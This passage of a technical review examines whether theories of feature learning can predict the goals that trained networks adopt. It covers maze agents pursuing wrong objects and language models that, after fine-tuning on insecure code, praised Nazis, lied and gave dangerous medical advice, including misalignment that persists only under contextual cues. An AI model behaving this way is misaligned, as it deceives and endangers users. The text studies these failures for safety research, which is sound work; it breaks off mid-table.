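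Xu and colleagues suggest learning the feature map from unlabelled data that extends beyond the labelled training range, and add that pretraining may map new inputs into the range of the head's training data. Pretraining an encoder on many kinds of pictures would expose it to red lines and gems even if the head had not been trained on them, so the encoder would not be extrapolating when it processed them. This is the most favourable case for the restatement view.

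That makes the head's output more predictable, but not necessarily correct. The sine network succeeded because points at the same place on the circle had the same correct answer. If φ gives nearly the same activations for a level with the coin in the middle as for a level with the coin at the end, the head will move the agent right in both. The agent will competently pursue the wrong goal, even though its activations stay within the region of φ-space covered in training. Trinh and colleagues' results on the late activations of a CoinRun agent suggest something like this happens.

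### Theories of how features form

To predict φ at a new input before training, we need a theory of what φ will become. Theorems that rely on the NTK regime cannot provide one, because that regime excludes feature learning. Xu and colleagues' result can describe a wide head on frozen features, but not the training that produced those features. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* that widening a network under this regime's scaling lets it represent more functions but makes it less able to learn features.

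They propose a rule for what trained layers learn, called the Deep Neural Feature Ansatz (an ansatz is an assumed form that one then tests). For a layer with weight matrix W,

WᵀW ∝ (1/n) Σₚ gₚgₚᵀ,

where gₚ is the gradient of the network's output with respect to the layer's input on training example p. The right-hand side is the average gradient outer product. For a unit direction u, the left-hand side determines how strongly the layer responds to a change along u, and the right-hand side gives the average squared change in the output. So the claim is that a layer amplifies directions in proportion to their influence on the prediction.

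Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 small classification tasks. The median correlation between the two sides of the rule was above 0.85 once the starting weights were subtracted. They also proved the rule in restricted settings, such as training one layer at a time from zero under certain conditions. If the rule holds, it helps explain how a network can come to rely on a proxy. A feature that predicts the label well influences the output, so training amplifies it whether or not the designers care about it.

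They demonstrated this on pictures of trucks and planes with a small star added in the corner, gold for trucks and black for planes. The first layer's weights concentrated on the star. Another network was 90.8% accurate at telling whether people in photographs wore lipstick, and its gradient outer product highlighted the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with one person's lowered accuracy by 3.7 points, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.2 points, to slightly above chance. Such an inspection can reveal a proxy, but only after training.

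The rule holds for some networks but not all. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that for purely linear networks with L layers, trained by gradient flow from suitably balanced starting weights, WᵀW for the first layer equals the gradient outer product raised to the power 1/L. They also give a ReLU counterexample, the function max(x₁, 0) + max(x₂, 0). It needs only two hidden units, one per coordinate, so WᵀW is the identity matrix. Over inputs spread evenly across the four quadrants, the gradient outer product is ¼ times the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). This matrix has different eigenvalues along (1, 1) and (1, −1), so no positive power of it is proportional to the identity. The network therefore violates the rule even though it fits the target perfectly. The counterexample has no spare units, and Tansley and colleagues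 note that wider networks can represent the same function in ways that satisfy the rule.

*The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) takes a different approach, which covers any weight matrix in a model trained with weight decay of strength λ. Let zᵢ be the layer's input on example i and eᵢ the gradient of the loss with respect to its output Wzᵢ. If training has converged, the total gradient is zero, so

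W = −(1/nλ) Σᵢ eᵢzᵢᵀ.

It follows that Wu = 0 for any direction u perpendicular to every zᵢ. At convergence, no layer responds to input directions that were entirely absent from its training activations, even though the features changed during training. This extends the earlier observation about the linear head to every layer. But the condition is strict, and a red line in a maze probably doesn't meet it, because a red pixel combines colour channels that also appear in other pixels. The equation also contains the converged network's activations and errors, so it can't be used to predict them.

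Radhakrishnan and colleagues' second proposal comes closer to a forecast. Their recursive feature machine learns features without a neural network. It starts with kernel regression, in which similarity falls with distance. It then computes the average gradient outer product M of the fitted function, uses M to stretch the distance in influential directions and shrink it in others, fits again and repeats. On pictures in which a star revealed the class, its test accuracy rose from 55.8% to 100% with repeated fitting, as M concentrated on the star. On 12 face-classification tasks, the leading direction of M correlated above 0.99 with that of a trained network's first layer. Radhakrishnan and colleagues suggest that such machines might approximate the similarity function a network would have after training.

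Someone could therefore run the procedure on the training data and predict, before training a network, that it would probably rely on the star, which is a proxy. But the star was always in the same corner, which a matrix over pixels can pick out. The maze's goal appears in a different cell each time, so no fixed set of pixels marks it. The procedure also learns only input features and was compared with fully connected networks, whereas the maze agent is convolutional and generates its own training data as it learns. *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (2024) describes a deep version that builds further layers by alternating the outer product with untrained random maps. This reduces the difference in depth but not the others.

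So far, exact forecasts exist for simpler models. *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026) studies the linear version of the procedure on noisy regression problems, where the path of the feature matrices depends on the data, the noise and the regularisation. Much applied work uses these tools to describe existing models. For example, *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) runs recursive feature machines alongside a trained model to extract directions that represent concepts.

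### Path kernels

Another line of theory keeps the kernel formula and lets the similarity change during training. Pedro Domingos introduced it in 2020, and Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, extended it to the optimisers in common use. Let Θ_t be the network's parameters at time t, and let K_t(x, x′) be the inner product of the output's gradients at x and x′ with respect to those parameters. For training by gradient flow on N examples up to time T,

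f(x, Θ_T) = f(x, Θ₀) − (1/N) Σₙ ∫₀ᵀ K_t(x, xₙ) ℓ′ₙ(t) dt,

where ℓ′ₙ(t) is the derivative of the loss on example n with respect to the network's output at time t. The proof is the chain rule. The output at x changes at a rate equal to its gradient times the velocity of the parameters, and that velocity is a sum of the output gradients at the training points, each weighted by ℓ′ₙ. Integrating over time gives the formula.

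The formula doesn't require an infinitely wide network or fixed features, so it applies to networks outside the NTK regime. If K_t stays constant, it can come outside the integral, and the formula reduces to ordinary kernel regression. Guo and colleagues show that a similar formula holds for the average output of a network trained by stochastic gradient descent with a small learning rate, and for Adam with a modified similarity function and a larger error term. Their theorems assume smooth networks, so they cover ReLU networks only while no unit switches on or off.

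To use the formula, we need K_t(x, xₙ) for every moment of training, which requires the gradient at the new input x for each intermediate network. By the time we have these networks, we also have the final one, which gives f(x) directly. The formula describes how training examples contributed to an output, but it can forecast an output only when combined with a theory of how K_t evolves.

Guo and colleagues' experiments show how much K_t can change. They trained a network to separate points on a circle from points inside it. A point's 100 nearest neighbours by ordinary distance usually included both classes, but by the end of training, most of its nearest neighbours under the kernel belonged to its own class. Their experiment with handwritten digits is more relevant to our question. They trained a network on only the digits 0 to 4, computed the gradient vector for each image, and plotted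 the vectors on a two-dimensional map. Before training, the digits overlapped. Afterwards, 0 to 4 formed separate clusters, but 5 to 9, which were not in the training data, did not.

This fits the idea that training organises φ around the distinctions it rewards, but it is weaker evidence for a prediction about any particular unseen digit. The two-dimensional maps can distort distances, the vectors are parameter gradients, not the activations that later layers read, and the result came from examining the network after training.

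Guo and colleagues also propose a diagnostic: count the independent directions among the gradient vectors of the training inputs, then add the test inputs and count again. If the count rises, the test inputs use directions that training never adjusted. In their example, a network with six ReLU units learned y = 2x + 1 from inputs between 0 and 1.98. One unit switched on only for inputs above 2, so it received no training. The count rose when they added inputs above 2, and the test error stayed higher than in a network without such a unit.

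The diagnostic works there because 100 training points are plenty for a few parameters. In a network with far more parameters than training images, almost any new image, including an ordinary test image, would add a new direction. The count would rise whether or not the meaning had changed, which is the same problem as with convex hulls in high dimensions. Guo and colleagues' main theorem about errors doesn't help with semantic shifts either. For squared loss, it shows that the error left after training lies in the functions to which the final kernel assigns zero weight, but it averages over the training distribution, which contains no red lines.

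### The composed map is still piecewise linear

A defender of the coverage view can accept all of this and reply that the original theorems are still true. If φ and h are both ReLU networks, then h(φ(x)) is a single ReLU network in x, so Hein and colleagues' lemma about rays still applies to it, whatever features training produced. Rocha and colleagues distinguish the NTK argument, which concerns what gradient descent converges to, from the piecewise-linear picture, which concerns what the architecture can represent, and only the NTK argument depends on fixed features.

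The reply is correct, but we can learn little about goals from it, because piecewise linearity rules out almost nothing at ordinary inputs. For any finite set of distinct frames and any choice of action scores for each, some ReLU network produces exactly those scores. An agent that seeks yellow things, one that seeks lines and one that stands still can therefore all be piecewise linear, so we can't use piecewise linearity to determine which one training produced.

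Within a single region, the gradient gives the exact effect of changing the pixels, until a unit switches on or off. But moving a coin changes many pixels by large amounts and probably switches many units. We also need the trained network to know the region and its gradient.

Splitting the network into φ and h does tell us more than the claim that it is piecewise linear, because the split shows where errors can enter. Rocha and colleagues propose that an output is subject to the limits of every fitted component on the path that computes it. Even a head that handles colour and shape correctly will produce the wrong choice if φ encodes a red line as something else.

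The restated theorem is most useful when something optimises against the head. Suppose engineers train a linear reward head on a frozen encoder and let a planner search for the input with the highest predicted reward. As in the heating example, the predicted reward never levels off, so someone who knows w can predict which learned features the planner will keep trying to increase. But φ determines which images or plans contain those features, and the search will tend to favour inputs that φ encodes wrongly.

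## Experiments on agents trained by reinforcement

The minimum-norm formula for a linear head predicts which object a maze agent will favour if we know how strongly φ responds to colour and to shape. Two groups have measured such preferences in hundreds of agents trained from pixels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek traced much of the apparent preference for colour to the raw input. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more than colour, and fitted a similar formula to their agents' behaviour.

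### Reading one colour channel

In the simplified 5 × 5 maze, a training run took about 40 GPU minutes instead of 40 GPU hours, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek could train more than 1,000 agents. They drew the lines and gems in pure colours, with red, green and blue values of either 0 or 255. They also removed dead ends, so an agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. In most experiments they trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels. They ran every agent on the same 1,000 new levels.

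The measure of competence was episode length. A trained agent reached an object in about 4 steps and a random agent in about 96. The measure of preference was how often the agent reached a given object first. An agent heading for a yellow line ran over an invisible object in about 20% of levels, so reaching an object first in 80% of levels counted as a full preference.

The first 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line in mazes with textured backgrounds. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most stayed competent and strongly preferred the gem, which matches the 89% that Langosco and colleagues found in the original maze. But when Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents preferred the line. Both lines match the training goal in shape but not in colour, so a general preference for colour over shape doesn't explain the difference.

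Yellow has the value 255 in the red and green channels and 0 in the blue channel. An agent can therefore find a yellow line through its red values, its green values or both, and training rewards all three methods equally. On a black background, an agent cannot see an object whose value is 0 in the channel it uses. The table shows what this implies for each test.

| Test | Agent that uses the red channel | Agent that uses the green channel |
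|---|---|---|
| Red line or yellow gem | Sees both | Sees only the gem |
| Green line or yellow gem | Sees only the gem | Sees both |
| Red line or green line | Sees only the red line | Sees only the green line |

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds to test this explanation. Between a red and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, as we would expect if they used both channels. An agent that uses the green channel should prefer both the green line and the yellow gem to the red line. Across the 100 agents, a linear fit predicting the gem preference from the green-line preference had an R² of 0.56, a correlation of about 0.75. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that it had learned something about both shape and colour.

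This gives the coverage view some support, because the explanation uses only raw coordinates, but the explanation came after training. If we had applied the minimum-norm formula to the three channel values beforehand, it would have given the red and green channels a weight of ½ each, because the training goal is (1, 1, 0). A red line and a green line would then both be worth half as much as a yellow gem in every agent. Adding a feature for shape could make both lines worth more than the gem, but the formula would still treat red and green alike. The kernel formula for very wide networks has the same limitation, because if the outputs start at zero, the seed affects the result only through the choice of training levels. We can tell from the pixel values which methods of finding the line were available, but individual agents settled on different ones.

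Ramanauskas and Şimşek think red and green lines gave such different results at first because the background textures in the original game favour some colours over others. On black backgrounds, the two results were much more similar. On grey backgrounds, where a line shows up in all three channels, the difference disappeared, but many more agents lost their competence.

One experiment doesn't fit the explanation. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only one channel reveals the goal, and expected no misgeneralization. When tested on a yellow line and a red gem, about half the agents pursued each, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek could not explain why. It may be because the goal's green value was always 0 in training, so nothing determined how the network would respond to a goal with a green value of 255. Some of these agents seemed to avoid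 green and blue lines, and the researchers suggest that they may have perceived the lines as walls. If so, the agents were responding to unfamiliar colours as they had learned to respond to walls, which no theorem about distance from the training data would predict.

### One agent in five hundred

To look for rare behaviour, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White has the value 255 in all three channels, so an agent has even more ways to find the goal. They ran each agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 levels per pair, and searched the results for outliers.

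Only one of the 512 agents strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. Another did worse than a random agent when both objects were single-channel lines, but strongly preferred purple lines. Two did not prefer the white line to a yellow one, apparently because they ignored the blue channel.

Anyone who searches 512 agents in enough ways will find unusual ones, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek dismiss one agent with slightly circular preferences as a statistical artefact. But with 1,000 levels per test, the standard error of a preference is at most 1.6 percentage points, so chance in the test levels can't explain a strong preference.

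If a training procedure produces some behaviour once in 500 runs, an experimenter who trains 100 agents has about an 82% chance of never seeing it. A theory that correctly predicted the typical agent from the architecture and the training data would also miss this behaviour. At best, such a theory could give the probability that a single trained agent has a particular goal.

### Preferences that training left open

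Brown and Young varied the training goal instead of the seed. Their agents moved through 8 × 8 mazes, which they saw as 128 × 128 pixel images. An agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal object and −0.1 for every other step, and an episode lasted at most 200 steps. The 12 possible goal objects were crosses, pluses, diamonds and rings in black, red or blue.

They trained 12 agents on one goal each, then trained copies of each agent further on one of eight red or black goals, which gave another 96, for a total of 108. They also trained 190 agents with a distractor, a second object that earned no reward, at least some of them in two stages. Each stage lasted 3 million steps and used PPO, the algorithm Langosco and colleagues used.

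For the tests, Brown and Young added the colour green and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond, which made 24 objects and 276 pairs. They ran each of the 298 agents for 100 episodes on every pair and recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither.

An agent that has only ever needed to reach a red cross has had no reason to rank a green ring above a blue plus. Its choices could be inconsistent, for example ring over plus, plus over diamond and diamond over ring. Brown and Young tested this by giving each object a score for each agent and assuming that

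P(A over B) = σ(score of A − score of B),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). They fitted the 24 scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs and predicted the rest. The scores picked the object that the agent reached more often in 89.73% of these held-out pairs, when guessing would give 50%. The figure leaves out near-ties, in which the agent's preference differed by less than 10 percentage points.

This result bears on whether a behavioural objective is more than a summary made in hindsight. The scores form a simple reward function over objects, and they predicted choices that were not used to fit them. But those choices came from the same agent and involved objects it had already chosen between in other pairs. Predicting the scores from the agent's training alone is harder.

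### Value as a weighted sum of features

Brown and Young describe an object by a list u of ten numbers, one for each colour and shape, with a 1 for each feature the object has and a 0 for the others. Their model of an agent has ten adjustable numbers, w, where the real network has 4.8 million parameters. The agent's value for an object is

V(u) = u · Sw,

where S is a 10 × 10 table called the saliency matrix. The probability that the agent reaches a lone object is e^V/(1 + e^V), and with two objects, the agent chooses between them and doing nothing in proportion to e^V(a), e^V(b) and 1.

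The model then simulates training. It adjusts w by gradient ascent on the probability P of reaching the goal, plus τ times the entropy of P, which is highest when P is ½ and so stops the value from growing for ever. Brown and Young call the method latent policy gradients. For a single goal the gradient is

(1 − τV) P(1 − P) Sᵀu.

So every update moves w along the same direction, Sᵀu, until V reaches 1/τ. All the values of w that give the goal a value of 1/τ form a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space it lies in, and Sᵀu is perpendicular to it. Training therefore projects w onto the nearest point of the hyperplane:

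w = w₀ + [(1/τ − u·Sw₀) / ‖Sᵀu‖²] Sᵀu.

A second training stage projects the result onto the hyperplane for the new goal.

If w starts at zero, training on a goal u gives another object u′ the following fraction of the trained value:

V(u′) / V(u) = (u′ · SSᵀu) / (u · SSᵀu).

The matrix SSᵀ measures similarity between objects. Its diagonal entries determine how strongly each feature drives generalisation. Its off-diagonal entries allow training on one feature to raise or lower the value of another. Brown and Young observed this effect and call it feature confusion.

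For example, suppose SSᵀ has a 4 for each colour, a 1 for each shape and 0 everywhere else. These invented weights give the same result as the linear head whose φ responded twice as strongly to colour as to shape. After training on a yellow line, a yellow gem gets 4/5 = 0.8 of the trained value and a red line gets 1/5 = 0.2. Reversing the weights reverses the preference.

We can also add a second stage of training to the model. With the original weights and a trained value of 1, training on the yellow line makes yellow worth 0.8 and the line shape 0.2. If the agent is then trained on a yellow gem, it already values the gem at 0.8, so it needs only another 0.2, and four fifths of that goes to yellow. The values become 0.96 for yellow, 0.2 for the line shape and 0.04 for the gem shape. Without the first stage, the gem shape would have been worth 0.2. The agent would therefore prefer a red line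 to a red gem, although it was trained on the gem most recently. If the stages were reversed, it would prefer the red gem.

Brown and Young found all of these effects in their real agents. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued the cross shape much less than an agent trained only on the red cross, while its value for red increased. Values from the first stage persisted even when the two goals had nothing in common: after training on a blue diamond and then a red cross, an agent still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. Brown and Young compare the model to the Rescorla–Wagner theory of conditioning in animals, which predicts that an animal learns little about a new signal if another signal already predicts the reward.

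A distractor changes the direction of the update by adding a part to the gradient that lowers the value of the distractor's features. Training on a yellow line with a yellow gem as distractor would therefore push the agent away from gems, much as CoinRun agents trained with randomly placed coins learned that reaching the end of the level was not enough to earn the reward.

### How well the model fits

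The model has 57 fitted numbers: 55 entries of S, the constant τ and a common starting value for w. Brown and Young fitted a single set of values to all 298 agents. They measured the error by the KL divergence between the predicted and observed probabilities of the three outcomes, which is zero for a perfect prediction. The table compares the model with some alternatives. For the last column, they fitted each model only to agents with one training stage and then predicted the outcomes for agents with two.

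| Model | Fitted numbers | Error, fitted to all agents | Error on two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 57 | 0.1513 | 0.1851 |
| Same, ignoring the order of stages | 57 | 0.1534 | 0.2018 |
| Same, without feature confusion | 12 | 0.1765 | 0.2069 |
| Same, using only the last stage | 57 | 0.2041 | 0.2644 |
| Equal probability for each outcome | 0 | 0.3679 | 0.3776 |
| Separate feature values for every agent | 2,980 | 0.1247 | not applicable |

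The bottom row is the lowest error that any model can reach by adding up the values of an object's features. Brown and Young's model closed about nine tenths of the gap between that limit and the error from assigning equal probabilities. It also picked the preferred object in 87.71% of pairs, again excluding near-ties. When they left out episodes in which the agent reached neither object, the figure was 79.03%, which better measures how well the model predicts the choice between two objects.

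The version that ignores the order of training is almost as accurate when fitted to all agents. This weakens the case for the projection account, in which order matters. The difference is larger in the last column, perhaps because the similarities there come only from single-stage agents and can't adjust to compensate for the missing information about order. Brown and Young conclude that the effects of order are real but explain little of the variation, and that their model may not fully capture those effects.

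Among the fitted similarities, the cross has the highest entry on the diagonal of SSᵀ, at 8.88, followed by the ring and plus at about 6.1, blue at 4.84, red at 4.52 and diamond at 3.50. Black, which is also the colour of the walls, has only 1.59. The ranking seems to match the behaviour of two single-stage agents. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while the one trained on a red diamond preferred red objects strongly and diamonds only weakly.

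The whole matrix matches less well than its diagonal. For the red-cross agent, the similarity formula gives a blue cross 0.63 of the trained value and a red diamond 0.29, which correctly predicts that the agent follows shape. For the red-diamond agent, the formula gives 0.42 to both a red cross and a blue diamond, because the entries for feature confusion cancel the advantage of red. Starting w from its fitted value of −0.372 instead of zero gives the red cross only a slight lead. The model is accurate on average but underestimates a preference that Brown and Young use as their main example.

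The diagonal entries also don't all measure the same thing. No agent trained with a circle or a hollow diamond, so the entries for those shapes come only from how agents treated them in the tests. We can't read those numbers as the speed at which an agent would learn to value the shape.

### Similarities fitted to behaviour

Brown and Young's model is a simple case of the restatement view. If we treat Sᵀu as the representation of an object, V = w · Sᵀu is a linear head on a frozen representation. Training from zero on a single goal then gives exactly the kernel formula with one training example, even though the objective is a policy gradient.

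The formula resembles a theorem about the network, but Brown and Young chose its ten features because they had drawn the objects by combining colours and shapes, and they found the similarities by fitting the behaviour of agents that had already been trained and tested. They interpret SSᵀ as measuring similarity according to the policy network's architecture. The experiments don't establish this, since all the agents used the same architecture, algorithm, mazes and drawings of the objects. A different drawing of a diamond might change the entry for diamonds as much as a different network would.

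A derivation would begin with the network and the inputs and produce the similarities. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, did something close to this for a simpler problem. They distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the correct label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. In their theory, each of two features has a size a in the input and a separation μ between the two classes, which increases with its predictivity. They examined how much the output of the kernel for a two-layer ReLU network changed when they rescaled each feature. The network was more sensitive to feature 1 if

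a₁²μ₁² > a₂²μ₂².

If the two features are equally predictive, as colour and shape were in the maze, the network relies more on the larger one, though a linear network does not have this bias.

The theorem is weaker than this summary suggests. It assumes that the data vary little within each class, and it replaces the exact kernel with a quadratic approximation. The two sensitivities also first differ at the ninth derivative, so the result gives the direction of the bias but is a poor guide to its size.

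Hermann and colleagues trained an 18-layer convolutional network on pictures of a circle and a square, with the colour of each indicating the class. When both were equally reliable, the network relied more on the object that covered more pixels. When the circle's availability was four times the square's, the network favoured the circle even if it was less reliable. A person could measure the objects' sizes before training and so forecast this preference from raw coordinates. A feature such as "line-shaped" is harder to measure in pixels, because a network has to combine several pixels to detect a shape.

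Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, studied what happens when a misleading feature is common in the training data but not universal. They analysed linear networks on data that form clusters, with the misleading feature in the larger clusters. Networks learn the directions of large clusters faster. If the clusters lie at right angles to each other and each has its centre at distance 1 from the origin, then after training with squared error, the weight on a cluster's direction has size

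π / (s + π),

where π is the cluster's share of the data and s is the average variance within clusters. Suppose that one cluster has 98% of the data and another has 2%. With s = 0.5, the weights are 0.66 and 0.04. With s = 0.01, they are 0.99 and 0.67. So a small number of exceptions can correct a network if the data within each cluster vary little, but do much less if they vary a lot.

CoinRun with 2% randomised levels has the same structure, and the formula matches the finding that larger shares of random levels helped more. But the formula covers only linear networks, and Lim and colleagues' evidence for ReLU networks and an 18-layer convolutional network is experimental. The formula is also of little use for the yellow line, where there is no minority of levels to learn from.

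### Colour in one study and shape in the other

Both studies trained convolutional networks with PPO to find coloured shapes in small mazes. Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute most of the misgeneralisation to colour channels, while Brown and Young found that shape tended to drive generalisation. Brown and Young say their result agrees with earlier work on the inductive biases of convolutional networks (the preferences a network has before it sees any data), but that work gives only weak support for a general preference for shape.

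In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), which Hermann and colleagues cite, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues tested whether a convolutional network would match a picture of an object to another object of the same shape or to one of the same colour. On photographs from psychology experiments, it chose the same shape 68% of the time. However, the network had been trained on ImageNet, whose labels mostly name kinds of object that differ in shape. Hermann and colleagues also cite studies in which networks trained on ImageNet classified pictures mainly by texture.

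Their other source is *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018), in which Feinman and Lake trained convolutional networks on objects named by either shape or colour. The networks needed fewer examples to learn the colour names, because a single pixel can reveal an object's colour while recognising a shape takes many pixels. This suggests that the architecture makes colour easier to learn, and that a preference for shape comes from the training data.

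The closest comparison to the maze is an experiment by Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017), reported in *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*. They used policy gradient to train an agent in a simulated 3D room to walk into the object that matched a word. Some words were made up and always went with one colour and one shape, such as "dax" for a black pencil. They then asked for a "dax" and offered a blue pencil and a black fork. An agent that had also learned eight colour words and eight shape words chose by colour, while one that had learned 20 shape words and no colour words chose by shape. The network was the same in both cases, so Hill and colleagues attribute the preference for shape to the training data. They suggest that the agent chooses by colour when the data are balanced because it receives colour directly in its input.

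Averaging explains part of the disagreement between Brown and Young's result and the claim that colour is easier to learn. In their fitted similarities, red and blue are stronger than diamonds, circles and hollow diamonds but weaker than crosses, pluses and rings. The average for colours is also low because it includes black, which an agent can't use to tell an object from a wall. If Brown and Young had trained only on red and blue diamonds, they might have reported a preference for colour.

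The goals also differed in how many colour channels they used. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's yellow goal appeared in two channels, so an agent could rely on either one, while the main colours in Brown and Young's mazes used a single channel each. The two groups also used different convolutional networks, backgrounds and training lengths. In the original maze, an object that survived the shrinking covered only one to four pixels, so its shape was barely visible. In the two later studies, each cell was at least 12 pixels wide. Neither group trained its agents on the other's objects, so we can't say which of these differences is responsible.

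"Convolutional networks prefer colour" and "convolutional networks prefer shape" are therefore both poor forecasts for a new agent. A forecast from theory may still be possible, because a kernel compares particular inputs, and the same architecture could make a red diamond similar to other red objects and a red cross similar to other crosses. But such a forecast would need the exact pictures and training data as well as the architecture, and would have to account for differences between seeds.

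Ritter and colleagues also compared 15 networks that differed only in their random starting weights and had almost identical accuracy on ImageNet. On the psychology photographs, the networks chose the object with the same shape 62.8% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points between networks. All 15 ended up preferring shape, so the seed changed only the strength of the preference, whereas in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's mazes it also changed the direction.

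Brown and Young trained each agent with a single seed. They argue that having many related training sequences serves a similar purpose to running several seeds. This is reasonable for the general pattern, since one unlucky seed can't produce a trend across 298 agents. But the experiments don't show how much a second agent with the same training would differ from the first. Some of their model's remaining error may come from the choice of seed, and a better similarity matrix wouldn't remove that part.

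## Experiments on language models

Brown and Young knew which features mattered in their mazes because they had drawn the objects. Nobody has a list of the features that matter in a language model (a network trained to continue text), and even the distance between two texts is hard to define. But language models allow an experiment that helps separate the raw input from the learned representation. Researchers fine-tune a finished model (train it further) on a narrow set of examples, then ask it unrelated questions.

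### Insecure code

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several models on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security hole and no warning about it. Afterwards the models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published the work in 2026.

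The researchers measured emergent misalignment by asking open questions such as "How do I make a quick buck?" and having another model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions, but only 6% on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) repeated the experiment on the Qwen model and sampled 400 answers. Of the coherent ones, 6.6% were misaligned, close to the 4.7% originally reported.

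Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code, but users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. Neither dataset produced broad misalignment.

A rule that uses only the distance from the test question to the training text would not have predicted this pattern, because it would give nearly the same prediction for all three datasets. "How do I make a quick buck?" shares almost no words with a request for Python code, and it is about equally far from the requests in each dataset. One control has the same requests as the harmful dataset, and the other has the same answers. Betley and colleagues suggested that the difference comes from what the code implies about its author, since a teacher's request explains the security hole without any malice.

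### Distance measured before fine-tuning

If the relevant shift happens in the representation, distances in φ should predict behavior better than distances in text. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai et al., 2026) tested this on 12 combinations of model and dataset. The models had between 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the datasets contained insecure code or bad medical, financial or sports advice. For each of 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way, the study measured how far the prompt's activations lay from the average activations of the training prompts, in a middle layer of the model before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, a judge model scored how harmful each answer was. Prompts closer to the training average tended to get more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. For the models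 before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07.

The formula for a linear head on a frozen representation gives a reason to expect this, although Li and colleagues don't derive their measure from it. The head's output at x is Σ αᵢ φ(xᵢ)·φ(x). If every training example pushes equally hard towards harmful answers, all the αᵢ equal the same number α, and the output is nα μ·φ(x), where n is the number of training examples and μ is the average of their activations. Among prompts with activations of similar length, the output should change most for those whose activations point most nearly in the same direction as μ.

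This is the best evidence so far for the restatement view, because the similarities come from the model before it is trained on the harmful data. But the method forecasts less well than −0.73 suggests. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise. They also reported the layer with the best correlation, which they could identify only afterwards, though the correlation appeared across many layers. For the three advice datasets, the closest prompts also tended to be the most open-ended, which leave more room for a harmful answer. And the method only ranks prompts for a given dataset, so it can't be used to predict whether the insecure code will do more damage than the same code written for a class.

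Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found a weaker relation for individual questions. Activations from before fine-tuning explained 20% to 50% of the variation in how aligned the answers were afterwards. They also note that fine-tuning the same model on different narrow datasets produced noticeably different scores, so the starting model does not determine everything.

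The format of the training data matters too. When Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, while keeping the content, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average. Meaningless changes to a prompt can also have a large effect. They made 200 variants of each of the eight original questions by appending random tokens. The average harm score differed by more than 50 points between variants of the same question, and distance from the training average hardly predicted the differences, with correlations between −0.06 and −0.12. A direction fitted to the fine-tuned model's own scores on other prompts predicted them better (correlations of 0.53 to 0.75), but it can only be fitted after fine-tuning. So φ is not simply a map of meanings, and changes that a person would consider irrelevant can move an input within it.

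*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) fine-tuned models to adopt a persona, such as an unsafe adviser, and compared how often it appeared inside and outside the training domain. After both rates were converted with the inverse of the normal distribution function, they often fell on a straight line. We would expect this if the persona appears whenever a normally distributed score passes a threshold, and training raises the average score by Δ in its own domain and by a fixed fraction of Δ elsewhere. When fine-tuning changed only three consecutive layers, the line was steeper for early layers than for deep ones, so changes to early layers carried over more to other domains. The slope would be useful for forecasting a new model's behavior if it could be derived from φ, but here it was measured on models that had already been fine-tuned and tested.

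### Spread that depends on context

In CoinRun, randomising 2% of levels was enough to change the agent's goal. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether adding harmless data would similarly remove harmful behaviour in language models, and found that the behaviour often survived in contexts that resembled the harmful part of the training data. One experiment fine-tuned models on recipes that contained a poisonous ingredient only if the dish was fish. Others mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, or trained on one and then the other. The table compares ordinary questions with questions that contained a cue, such as a fishing trip or an instruction to format the answer as a Python string.

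| Fine-tuning data | Model | Misaligned, ordinary questions | Misaligned, with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
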